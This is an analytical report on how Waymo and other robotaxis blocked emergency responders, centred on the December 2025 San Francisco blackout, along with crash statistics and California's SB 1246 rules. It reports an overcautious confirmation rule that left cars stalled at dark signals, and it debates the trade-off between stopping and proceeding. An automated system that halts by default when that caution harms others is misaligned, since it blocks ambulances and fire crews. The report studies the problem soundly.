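On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. According to Waymo's filing, they drove through dark intersections for hours without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and responses slowed. Some cars stayed at intersections while they waited for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 p.m.

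Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that the company's cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and asked the company to take the cars off the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Tow truck operators spent hours removing the cars.

Waymo at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential. Its lawyer told the CPUC on January 9 that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company disclosed the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two for every car in the area. SFCTA described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have mistaken stops for cars.

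More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, at least 63 by SFCTA's count. Waymo reasonably argued that the total does not measure its effect on traffic, because it includes cars that were just stuck behind other vehicles. The CPUC meant to count only stops in which a car could not proceed without outside help, but Waymo says it sometimes needs an expert review to tell whether help was necessary.

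Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, that would be fewer than 23 stops per 100 crossings. Most crossings therefore went well, but the rest were enough to block streets across the city.

Waymo traced the problem to a rule from its early deployment that had its cars request confirmation "out of an abundance of caution". The rule had worked in smaller outages, and people could easily handle occasional requests from a few dozen cars. But when a third of the city's signals were out, hundreds of cars sent requests faster than people could answer them.

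A backlog may not have been the only cause. Smith suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connections or rejected the assistants' advice. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Having more assistants on duty would not have freed cars that had lost their connection.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote assistance at a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also told the supervisors that it would keep a line open to the city during large events (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

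These changes are evidence about what caused the stops. Waymo gave its cars information about the outage and permission to act on it, but did not announce better cameras. Based on Waymo's account, most of the stops at dark signals look like expectation failures, because drivers count on each other to take turns at a dead light. Some of the requests could still have come from doubt about whether a light was off.

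The next emergency may not resemble this one. Koopman told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could leave rubble in the road and cut the networks Waymo uses to mark a region. Permission to cross dark intersections would solve only part of this problem.

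### How a backlog grows

A simple queue shows how quickly remote assistance can fall behind. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose cars send 600 requests an hour to 20 operators, and each operator clears 20 an hour, or one every three minutes. Together they clear 400 an hour, so the backlog grows by 200 an hour. If operators answer requests in order, a new request has to wait for the whole backlog ahead of it:

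wait = backlog / requests cleared per hour

| Time since the surge began | Requests received | Requests cleared | Backlog | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 150 | 100 | 50 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 200 | 100 | 15 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 600 | 400 | 200 | 30 minutes |

The wait passes two minutes, the CPUC's threshold for counting a stop, only four minutes into the surge. The delay also outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 300 an hour after the first hour, the operators cut the backlog by 100 an hour and need two more hours to clear it.

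Real conditions could be worse, because a car that waits 15 minutes at an intersection blocks others, and some of those will send requests of their own. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry and warns that they can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

The company could hire ten more operators, who would sit idle on most days. It could also let the cars handle half of these cases without an operator, which would cut the requests to 300 an hour and prevent any backlog. Waymo's blackout setting takes this second approach. A third option is to reorder the queue. If one request in ten came from a car blocking an intersection or an ambulance, operators could take those 60 an hour first and answer them almost at once, while cars in harmless places waited longer.

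### What the Markey inquiry found

To replace the invented numbers with real ones, we would need to know how often cars request remote assistance, which the companies have kept private. In February 2026, Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene.

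Waymo did give its staffing, which is about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is roughly one for every 43 cars, which could be enough on a normal afternoon but far too few in a blackout. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driver's license rather than an American one. None of the other six companies used assistants overseas. Waymo's specially trained team for collisions and police contact is in the United States.

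Markey's office also compared latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Average one-way latency ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those overseas. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Delay matters more when remote staff drive a car directly, which Tesla allows at up to 10 miles an hour.

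These differences hardly matter for a car that has already stopped, since the extra tenth of a second to the Philippines is trivial beside a 15-minute queue. The delay matters more if an assistant advises a moving car, which travels another 1.1 meters in that time at 25 miles an hour. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance.

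The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on an assistant's advice is a strong counterexample to the companies' unanimous claim that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The inquiry found no federal standards for the assistants' qualifications, location or response times. Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA asking it to investigate, but allowed that remote assistants "may, in fact, be an important redundancy mechanism". He also planned legislation on licenses, latency and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

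### The case for stopping, and the alternatives

Driving on while uncertain can kill someone, as it did in the Uber crash in Tempe. A blocked street usually costs people a few minutes, while a death is permanent. On that reasoning, a car should stop whenever:

chance of a collision × harm of a collision > harm of blocking the road

Suppose that proceeding has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a person with 40 years, or about 21 million minutes, left to live. The expected loss is about 210 minutes of life. A two-minute stop that delays 20 people causes a total delay of 40 minutes, so stopping is clearly better. After an hour in the invented queue, the same stop lasts 30 minutes and the total delay is 600 minutes. Proceeding is now better, unless the dark streets have also made a collision much more likely. This comparison is crude because it treats a minute in traffic as equal to a minute of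 lost life and leaves out any ambulance in the line. But it shows why a level of caution that suits one car on an ordinary day can be wrong for hundreds of cars in an outage.

A car can instead leave the lane before it stops. Late in the December outage, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park. This works when there is space at the curb and the car can still reach it safely. But after a collision with a person, or with something the car can't identify, the car should stay still until somebody has checked around and under it, even if it blocks the road.

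A company can also vary the level of caution by place and time. Waymo lawyer Allison Drutchas told a federal safety forum that a car should sometimes "trust its opinion and proceed" without waiting for an answer. This is reasonable at a dark intersection, where human drivers follow the same four-way rule. But the company has to recognize the situation early and mark the right area. If it marks too large an area, its cars will be less careful at intersections where nothing is wrong. The planner could also penalize a stop across a fire station's driveway or on rail tracks far more heavily than one beside an empty curb, and accept more uncertainty to avoid blocking them.

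Letting responders move the car depends much less on the software, and it seems to be how the blockage on Nueces Street in Austin ended. Remote assistants can be slow even when they are available. Zoox said some of its robotaxis took about 10 minutes to free from an area of Las Vegas blocked by police activity.

Having responders move the car works for one car in front of one ambulance, but not for a fleet, because each car takes somebody away from other work. Waymo knew of two cars that responders had moved during the San Francisco outage, and the company and city officials later agreed that the city's responders were moving cars too often. In one case, a Waymo car drove into an emergency scene inside an area the cars were supposed to avoid, and a firefighter had to leave the crew's work to deal with it.

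## How often it happens, and how human drivers compare

A firefighter who has to leave a rescue to move a robotaxi has good reason to resent it. But Waymo's cars are in far fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers are, which is the industry's strongest defense. Waymo's latest safety data, through June 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

### The crash record

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
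|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo takes the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage in the counties where its cars operate. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes aren't reported to police. Both the human and Waymo rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

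Waymo's cars had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark and 86 percent fewer with cyclists. The smallest reduction for any type of injury crash was 48 percent, for rear-end crashes, which made up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

The rates count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. If a robotaxi travels 100 miles and then collides with a human driver, its fleet also has one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing that rate with the human drivers' one crash in 200 miles would wrongly make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous.

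The 95 percent reduction means that Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few crashes, chance could have affected the result. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 percent. The count may also be slightly low, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only once it has a police report confirming the injury.

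*Rise of the machines*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion by another method. The researchers read crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles through 2024, and compared them with about 900,000 vehicles in police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, it was 0.19 times the human rate (0.11 to 0.32). The researchers judged the crashes independently of Waymo, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the narratives.

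Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in that difference. Much of the rest is probably because the institute's region includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the streets its cars use. Dense city streets usually have more crashes, so the institute's estimate of 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds in San Francisco may understate the reduction. Waymo's estimate of 90 percent fewer injury crashes depends on how well its benchmark matches the streets its cars use.

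Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found that 28 percent of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 percent of human-driven ones. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. But as Waymo points out, crashes with air bag deployments also fell by 82 percent, and empty cars can't explain that drop because air bags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

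Robotaxis could also add traffic, which would offset some of the benefit. If a Waymo mile has 18 percent of the injury-crash risk of a human-driven mile, total injury crashes would rise only if fewer than 18 percent of Waymo's miles replaced human driving. Nearly half of its California miles are driven without a passenger, according to Hubbard, so more than half could replace human driving. That share would be smaller if many riders would otherwise have taken a bus or a train.

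Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. At the human rate in the institute's data, cars would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If Waymo had three, the difference could be luck, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. Koopman estimated that Waymo's cars would need to drive a billion miles before anyone knows how they compare, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

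The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo's benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so beating it doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a careful person. Waymo says there are no public data for an equally broad comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. Impact NYC has nevertheless claimed that Waymo's cars have a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says this is wrong. Waymo's data include about three serious crashes, so any such comparison depends heavily on which crashes each side counts as serious.

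These results don't extend to Tesla, Zoox or other operators, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which the evidence supports well.

### What a good average leaves out

Waymo's comparison includes the risk that someone will run into a robotaxi that has stopped unexpectedly, but not incidents in which a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without a collision or incidents involving closed freeway lanes. It also omits crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA but in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers don't count untouched vehicles either.

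Koopman and Widen argue that such omissions come from how the industry defines safety. Its standards describe safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Companies often reduce this to a "positive risk balance", meaning their cars do less harm overall than human drivers. Koopman and Widen would instead define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. A positive risk balance could be one of them, but a company couldn't use it to excuse breaking the others.

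Koopman and Widen think people would see an unreasonable risk in a company programming its cars to break the law by rolling through stop signs, even if a study showed that cars that did so had fewer rear-end collisions and caused less harm overall. The company could also be liable for negligence if a car skipped a required stop and hit a pedestrian it had not detected.

Another constraint is who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, total deaths would fall to 50, but pedestrian deaths would rise to 40. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10. Pedestrians would bear more risk for other people's safety without having agreed to it.

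Waymo's record shows the opposite for pedestrians, whose injury crashes fell by more than the average. Crash data can't show whether the risk has risen for people waiting for an ambulance. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the San Francisco Fire Department's 74 robotaxi incidents were around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. The district is one of the city's busiest for emergency calls, so cars that behaved the same way everywhere would still get in the way more often there. That may explain the concentration, but the district's residents still bear more of the risk.

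Koopman and Widen also want to count patterns of losses. If a company's vehicles delay ten fire engines by a minute each, nobody may be injured, but the incidents together could show that the company has not fixed a known problem. Their definition of risk covers repeated and correlated losses, and how much those losses matter to the people affected.

Someone who judges automated cars by their average safety could reply that constraints also lead to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modeled when to deploy automated cars and found that waiting for much safer cars could lead to more harm than deploying ones only slightly safer than human drivers. By Waymo's figures, its cars prevented about 55 serious crashes in 271 million miles. Obstruction would have to cause a similar number of serious injuries to cancel that benefit. The documented cases fall far short of this, although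 nobody routinely traces what happens to patients after a delay.

Koopman argues in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that the public doesn't have to accept blocked fire trucks in order to save lives, and that safety drivers or properly run remote monitoring could prevent many of the failures. He is right about many failures, though some hesitation probably does prevent crashes. One of his readers replied that human drivers also cause plenty of non-fatal disruption, and that criticism of robotaxis tends to treat human driving as harmless.

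### School buses as a test

The overall injury rate hardly reflects a fault like the one that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. Illegally passing a bus without hitting anyone adds no injuries, and even with one serious crash, Waymo's injury rate would still be far lower than that of human drivers. Someone who judged safety only by the average could therefore tolerate a known fault that endangers children, even though a software change might remove it with little downside for anyone else.

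Koopman and Widen's approach works better here. Drivers must stop for the arm, and a good record with pedestrians elsewhere doesn't excuse the car's failure to do so. Waymo changed the software before a good estimate of injuries was possible, as it would have to if the rule were treated as a constraint.

But their approach is less helpful for deciding what to do when some violations continue, as they did after Waymo's fix. If the constraint allows no violations, no large fleet could be sure of meeting it, and neither could human drivers. If it requires the cars to do at least as well as a careful person, regulators need to know how often the cars and careful drivers pass a bus per encounter. The average is a sensible guide to whether a fleet should be on the road at all, while a constraint is a better guide to which faults the company must fix. Under either approach, judging whether a fix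 has gone far enough requires those per-encounter rates, which are missing.

### Why most of these failures have no sound rate

For most expectation failures, the public has an incomplete count of incidents and almost no information about how often the cars were in situations where they could have failed.

San Francisco's fire log included only the 74 incidents that crews wrote up, so the true number is at least 74, provided the reports were accurate and contained no duplicates. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how often robotaxis met a fire engine on a call and let it through. The log covered only driverless cars, so human drivers who blocked fire engines would not have appeared in it.

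Incident rates per mile can be misleading. If a company expands into quiet suburbs, its cars drive many more miles without meeting many more ambulances. Blocked ambulances per million miles would then fall even if the cars handled each ambulance as before. The San Francisco power outage is a partial exception, since Waymo published both how many dark traffic signals its cars had crossed and how often they had stopped.

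Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all the kinds of mistakes they describe. A fair comparison would need to use the same measure for automated vehicles and human drivers, in the same places and at the same times of day.

| Failure | Opportunity to count | Evidence that would cover both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an emergency vehicle | Each meeting with a vehicle on a call | Cameras on fire engines and ambulances that record every driver they meet |
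| Passing a stopped school bus | Each approach to a bus with its stop arm out | Cameras on buses that record drivers who stop as well as those who pass |
| Entering a closed lane | Each closure that a vehicle reaches | Traffic counts and video at the same closures |
| Disobeying an officer's signal | Each signal meant for that driver | Continuous video of the intersection |

Tickets are a poor way to compare human drivers with robotaxis. An officer usually has to see a human driver's violation to ticket it, while a robotaxi's own cameras may record every violation it commits. Comparing human drivers' tickets with a company's full log would therefore make the robotaxis look worse than they are. Comparing tickets for both would make the robotaxis look better than they are if police have no practical way to cite a driverless car.

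The public incident records therefore don't allow a fair comparison with human drivers for any of the four failures. They don't show whether robotaxis block ambulances more or less often per encounter than human drivers do, and they can't confirm Waymo's claim that its updated cars are better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. The crash results don't answer these questions either, because a car that is excellent at avoiding collisions can still be poor at following an officer's directions.

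### What a growing fleet does to a rare fault

Even without a full set of data, simple arithmetic can prevent some mistakes. Suppose a fault blocks an emergency vehicle once every 5 million miles on average:

expected events per week = miles per week / miles per event

| Miles per week | Expected events per week | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 0.1 | 10 weeks |
| 5 million | 1 | 1 week |

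The cars in the second fleet are no worse than those in the first, but there are more of them, or they drive more. A city that used to hear about the fault five times a year would now hear about it every week, and its residents might reasonably think the software had deteriorated. Even though it hadn't, the harm to the city would be ten times as great.

The second fleet is close to Waymo's real size. Waymo's cars drove about 3.9 million miles a week from April through June 2026, so they would encounter this hypothetical fault roughly every nine days. If mileage grew fivefold, as the fleet is planned to, they would encounter it about four times a week. This calculation shows why Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of "quirks" into "problems".

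Chance also makes weekly counts uneven. If events are independent and average one a week, about 37 percent of weeks will have none and 26 percent will have two or more. At that rate, two blocked ambulances in one week would be weak evidence of a new fault. Cars with the same software tend to fail together, so real counts would be even more uneven.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a company reports that its cars have met 1,000 stopped school buses since an update and passed none illegally. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the chance of failure at each encounter is p, the chance of no failures in n independent encounters is:

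(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this expression to 0.05 and solve for p. When n is large, the answer is close to:

upper bound = 3 / n

After 1,000 encounters without a failure, the bound is three failures per 1,000. If the true rate were that high, the cars would complete 1,000 encounters without a failure only about 5 percent of the time. But a fleet that met 1,000 buses every school day could pass three of them a day and still be consistent with the company's record. Lowering the bound to one failure in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters without a failure.

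The same rule applies to crashes per mile. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta and lists a 100 percent reduction for each city, but the three results are not equally strong.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
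| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, even the upper bound is less than a third of the human rate. The upper bound is just below the human rate in Austin and above it in Atlanta, so zero crashes in Atlanta would not be surprising even if Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers.

The rule assumes that someone would have noticed every failure and that the encounters are independent and similar to future ones. A thousand encounters with the same bus on the same wide road provide little evidence about a narrow street in the rain. A software update also weakens the evidence, because the clean record belongs to the old version. Waymo's August 2025 release, which exposed the school bus fault, is an example.

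### Estimating what nobody reported

When two organizations keep separate lists of the same kind of incident, the overlap gives a rough idea of how many both missed. Suppose a fire department logged 60 blocked vehicles in a year, the robotaxi company logged 40, and 20 incidents were on both lists. The company caught 20 of the department's 60, or a third. If it also caught a third of all incidents, its 40 must be a third of the total:

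estimated total = (60 × 40) / 20 = 120

The two lists contain 80 different incidents between them, so about 40 went unrecorded.

This method assumes that both lists cover the same streets and period and use the same definition of a blockage. It also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other, which is doubtful here. A ten-minute blockage of a fire engine will probably be on both lists, while a 20-second delay may be on neither. The overlap would then be too large and the estimated total too low. If the company added incidents to its own list because the fire department had complained about them, the estimate would be lower still.

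Poor matching raises the estimate instead. If redacted dates and street names hid five of the 20 matches, only 15 would be counted and the estimate would rise to 160. A company could let a neutral researcher compare exact times and locations privately, then publish only the three counts. To turn the estimated total into a rate, the researcher would also need to know how many emergency vehicles the cars had met.

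## How regulators turned expectations into rules

A regulator can hold a robotaxi company responsible for blocking an ambulance without knowing how often this happens, but it needs a more precise rule than the demand in NHTSA's July 2026 letter that driverless cars "get out of the way". An enforceable rule has to specify a duty, a limit, the responsible party, what counts as evidence and the consequences of a breach. California's rules cover these in some detail, although the state's fines for blocking emergency crews don't start until 2028.

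| Duty of the company | Limit | Consequence of a breach | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have its cars obey traffic law | Any violation an officer sees | DMV review, then possible permit action | July 1, 2026 |
| Answer emergency responders | 30 seconds | Possible permit action | July 1, 2026 |
| Direct its cars away from an emergency | Two minutes after an official's message | Possible permit action | July 1, 2026 |
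| Send a technician to an obstructing car | "Immediately" | Up to $5,000 per violation | July 1, 2028 |
| Stop obstructing an emergency | 30 minutes after an official requests a technician | Up to $10,000 per car | July 1, 2028 |

The first three duties come from Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law, and from the regulations the DMV adopted in April 2026. The last two come from Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the final text.

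### Citing a car with no driver

A traffic ticket normally goes to the driver. When a car has no driver, a 2024 law has police address a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. Assemblymember Phil Ting called the law a direct response to events in San Francisco, where driverless cars had impeded fire trucks and driven into crime scenes, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine.

The notice serves as evidence rather than a fine. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said in *Waymos, robotaxis can now be ticketed by California police. But how?* (2026) that the department reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company has to fix. If the company can't fix the problem, or its cars keep breaking the law, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit.

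This suits software better than a small fine would, because a company could pay the fine and leave the software unchanged. The weakness is that much depends on the DMV's judgment. The permit rules don't set how many notices trigger action.

The California DMV can limit a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a test driver in the car. It can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", as it did for Waymo's freeway restriction in November. To get a restriction lifted, the company, which holds the vehicle logs, must prove its case with data on how it has dealt with the problem.

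### Thirty seconds and two minutes

In 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department asked for manual control, quick contact with an operator and alerts about areas to avoid. California law now covers all three requests. If a car has an override system, the company must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency. The car must also have a two-way voice device that connects a nearby responder to remote staff within 30 seconds, and the company must answer its emergency telephone line within the same time. Whoever answers must be able to immobilize the car, let a responder move it, or have it move as the responder directs.

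The dispatcher's 53-minute wait on hold during the December 2025 power outage would clearly have violated this rule. But the rule limits only the time it takes to answer, so an operator could pick up in ten seconds and still not have moved the car ten minutes later.

The company itself certifies that it meets these requirements. Without that certification, the DMV can't renew or reinstate a permit, or approve an expansion of the conditions in which the cars may drive. Deployment permits have no expiry date, so a company already in commercial service would need the certification mainly to expand those conditions or recover a suspended permit.

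The two-minute rule applies to an emergency geofencing message, in which an official tells a company to keep its cars out of an area and for how long. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the message as barring cars from entering the area and requiring any already inside to leave. The statute requires only that the company "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area" within two minutes, and it sets no deadline for the cars to be gone.

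The California DMV kept that wording. Commenters objected that its draft regulations added requirements beyond the statute, and the DMV agreed and revised its definition of the area to match the law. A company can therefore send the direction on time and still have a car drive into the scene, as happened during the power outage when a Waymo car entered an area it was supposed to avoid.

The size of the area could also cause disputes. An official may identify the location by coordinates, a street address or just an intersection. Unless the message also gives a distance, the company has to decide how many blocks around the intersection to avoid. Officials in Austin got a much smaller boundary than they had expected. A standard message with a radius in feet would prevent that misunderstanding with almost no extra effort.

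### When the 30 minutes start

*California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the state would penalize companies whose cars block responders for more than 30 minutes. The law is narrower, because the 30 minutes start only when an official asks the company for a local incident technician, who comes to the scene and can drive or tow the car away. An official may ask for one after deciding that remote staff can't reasonably deal with the problem.

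Suppose a robotaxi stops across a fire station's driveway at noon. A firefighter reaches a remote assistant at 12:02, and the two of them try to move the car until 12:08, when the firefighter asks for a technician. The $10,000 penalty becomes possible only after 12:38, 30 minutes after that request. If the firefighter never asks, perhaps because the crew has found another way out, the 30-minute period doesn't begin.

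Even after 12:38, the company owes a penalty only if a city attorney or county counsel sues and the court decides to impose one. The court must weigh the severity and length of the obstruction, its consequences and whether it was a repeated problem, and it may consider causes beyond the company's control. California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a draft from May, gives a range of $1,000 to $10,000 for an obstructing vehicle, but the final law has no minimum.

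The limit should discourage companies from leaving cars stranded for hours with nobody nearby to collect them, but it is not demanding. If Waymo's disputed 2023 average of 10 minutes per retrieval is roughly right, the penalty applies only to the slowest retrievals.

The penalties may not change companies' behavior much either. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, keeping one more technician on call around the clock would cost $438,000 a year, about as much as 44 maximum penalties. A company that expected fewer than 44 such cases a year would save money by paying the penalties, so the threat to its permit probably matters more.

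### What a shorter delay costs

Most documented blockages of emergency crews were far shorter than 30 minutes. The Austin ambulance lost at most two minutes on Nueces Street. One of the stalled Cruise cars near the dying pedestrian in 2023 was stuck for a little over six minutes. Senator Dave Cortese's office promoted the bill in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* with the case of a car that was stranded near a grass fire and took about 30 minutes to move. That car might have escaped the larger penalty too, depending on when somebody asked for a technician.

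Tandon and colleagues point out that responders make decisions in seconds. By that standard, it is absurd that a 29-minute blockage carries no larger penalty. "Anytime we are blocked by any autonomous vehicle that matters," Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department told ABC7 San Francisco, in *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Elias described fire engines nose to nose with a Waymo car that had recognized the siren and stopped. If he is right about the car, this is an expectation failure to which the 30-minute limit would almost never apply.

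Shorter delays can still have consequences. The $5,000 penalty applies if the company fails to send a technician immediately, even if the car leaves soon afterward. An officer can issue a notice if the car broke a traffic law, and the DMV can act on the company's permit. But if a company sends a technician immediately and its car still holds up an ambulance for ten minutes, the new law sets no fine for the delay.

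Legislators considered stricter versions of the law. California Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) covers the March draft, which simply prohibited interfering with emergency operations. A later draft, in California Senate's *SB 1246* (2026), would have required technicians to reach the scene within 20 minutes 90 percent of the time. The final law leaves response times to guidelines that the DMV must adopt by July 2028.

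A flat ban matches what responders want, but it is hard to apply. In the 2023 Cruise case, the company and the fire department disagreed even about which lanes the cars had blocked. Under a flat ban, a court would have to settle such disputes for every brief stop. They can still arise under the final law, since a city has to show that the car obstructed or interfered with the emergency. But the law limits the larger penalty to cases where a car was in the way for over half an hour, which should be easier to prove. The request for a technician also gives both sides a starting time they can check against a recording.

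The 20-minute target would have applied across a company's whole operation and allowed one arrival in ten to be late, with no limit on how late. A company could have met it even if it left a car in front of a burning building for three hours.

Safety is another reason for regulators to be careful with very short time limits. If a company owed $10,000 for every minute its car blocked a fire engine, it would have a strong incentive to program its cars to move before anyone had checked around them. Koopman suspected that complaints about stranded cars had pushed Cruise toward this kind of programming before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

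The 30-minute limit is therefore a reasonable deadline for retrieving a car that nobody can move remotely, but a poor measure of whether robotaxis make way for ambulances. A fine that started low after two or three minutes and rose with time would cover more of the harm, if it exempted cars that stayed still because a person might be hurt.

### Who wanted the law and who opposed it

The service workers' union SEIU sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) lists labor, consumer and emergency responder groups among the bill's supporters, and automated vehicle companies and their associations among its opponents. Cities backed the bill because companies didn't have to send anyone when a car got stuck. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) argued on behalf of the League of California Cities that taxpayers shouldn't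 pay to move the cars.

*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, gives the fullest version of the opponents' case. It objects to "rigid, prescriptive rules" and prefers performance-based ones, which set a result and let the company choose how to reach it. The criticism has some force against the duty to send a technician, which, read literally, applies whenever an incident leaves a car obstructing traffic, even if a remote assistant could free it in two minutes. It has less force against the 30-minute limit, because a company can meet that limit in any way that gets the car out of the crew's path.

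Lawmakers also made only part of one of their own conclusions binding. The law's preamble states that people who control the cars remotely or give them "remote input" must be in the United States. But the binding section applies only to remote drivers, so it doesn't cover Waymo's remote assistants in the Philippines.

From July 2028, companies must send the DMV quarterly records of obstructions and response times, and the DMV must publish summary statistics for each manufacturer. These statistics could include some blockages that current immobilization reports omit because the car eventually drove off by itself.

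### Texas, San Francisco and Washington

Texas has put more weight on what a company must do before its cars carry anyone. In June 2026, EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported upcoming requirements for licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, after robotaxis had blocked first responders. The state can revoke a license. The usefulness of a plan depends on how well the company carries it out in an emergency, and Austin already had an understanding with companies about geofences when the March shooting happened. California's time limits are easier to check afterward, though its permit system also requires plans for dealing with responders.

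San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan has proposed charging companies a cost recovery fee whenever an automated vehicle impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. In July 2026, the city attorney was still drafting the legislation, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect by the end of the year.

This kind of fee needs no 30-minute threshold, but it would recover the city's costs rather than reflect the danger to a patient. If a fire engine and its crew cost a hypothetical $600 an hour, a three-minute blockage would cost the city $30. Mayor Daniel Lurie has put more emphasis on working with the companies and said he had seen improvements over the past couple of years.

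Federal rules were less advanced. According to Fischer, as of July 31, 2026, NHTSA had begun a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE-affiliated consortium on a national performance standard for automated vehicles. Congressman Kevin Mullin's bill would require a hotline with a 30-second response and geofences lasting up to 72 hours, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how the vehicles support responders.

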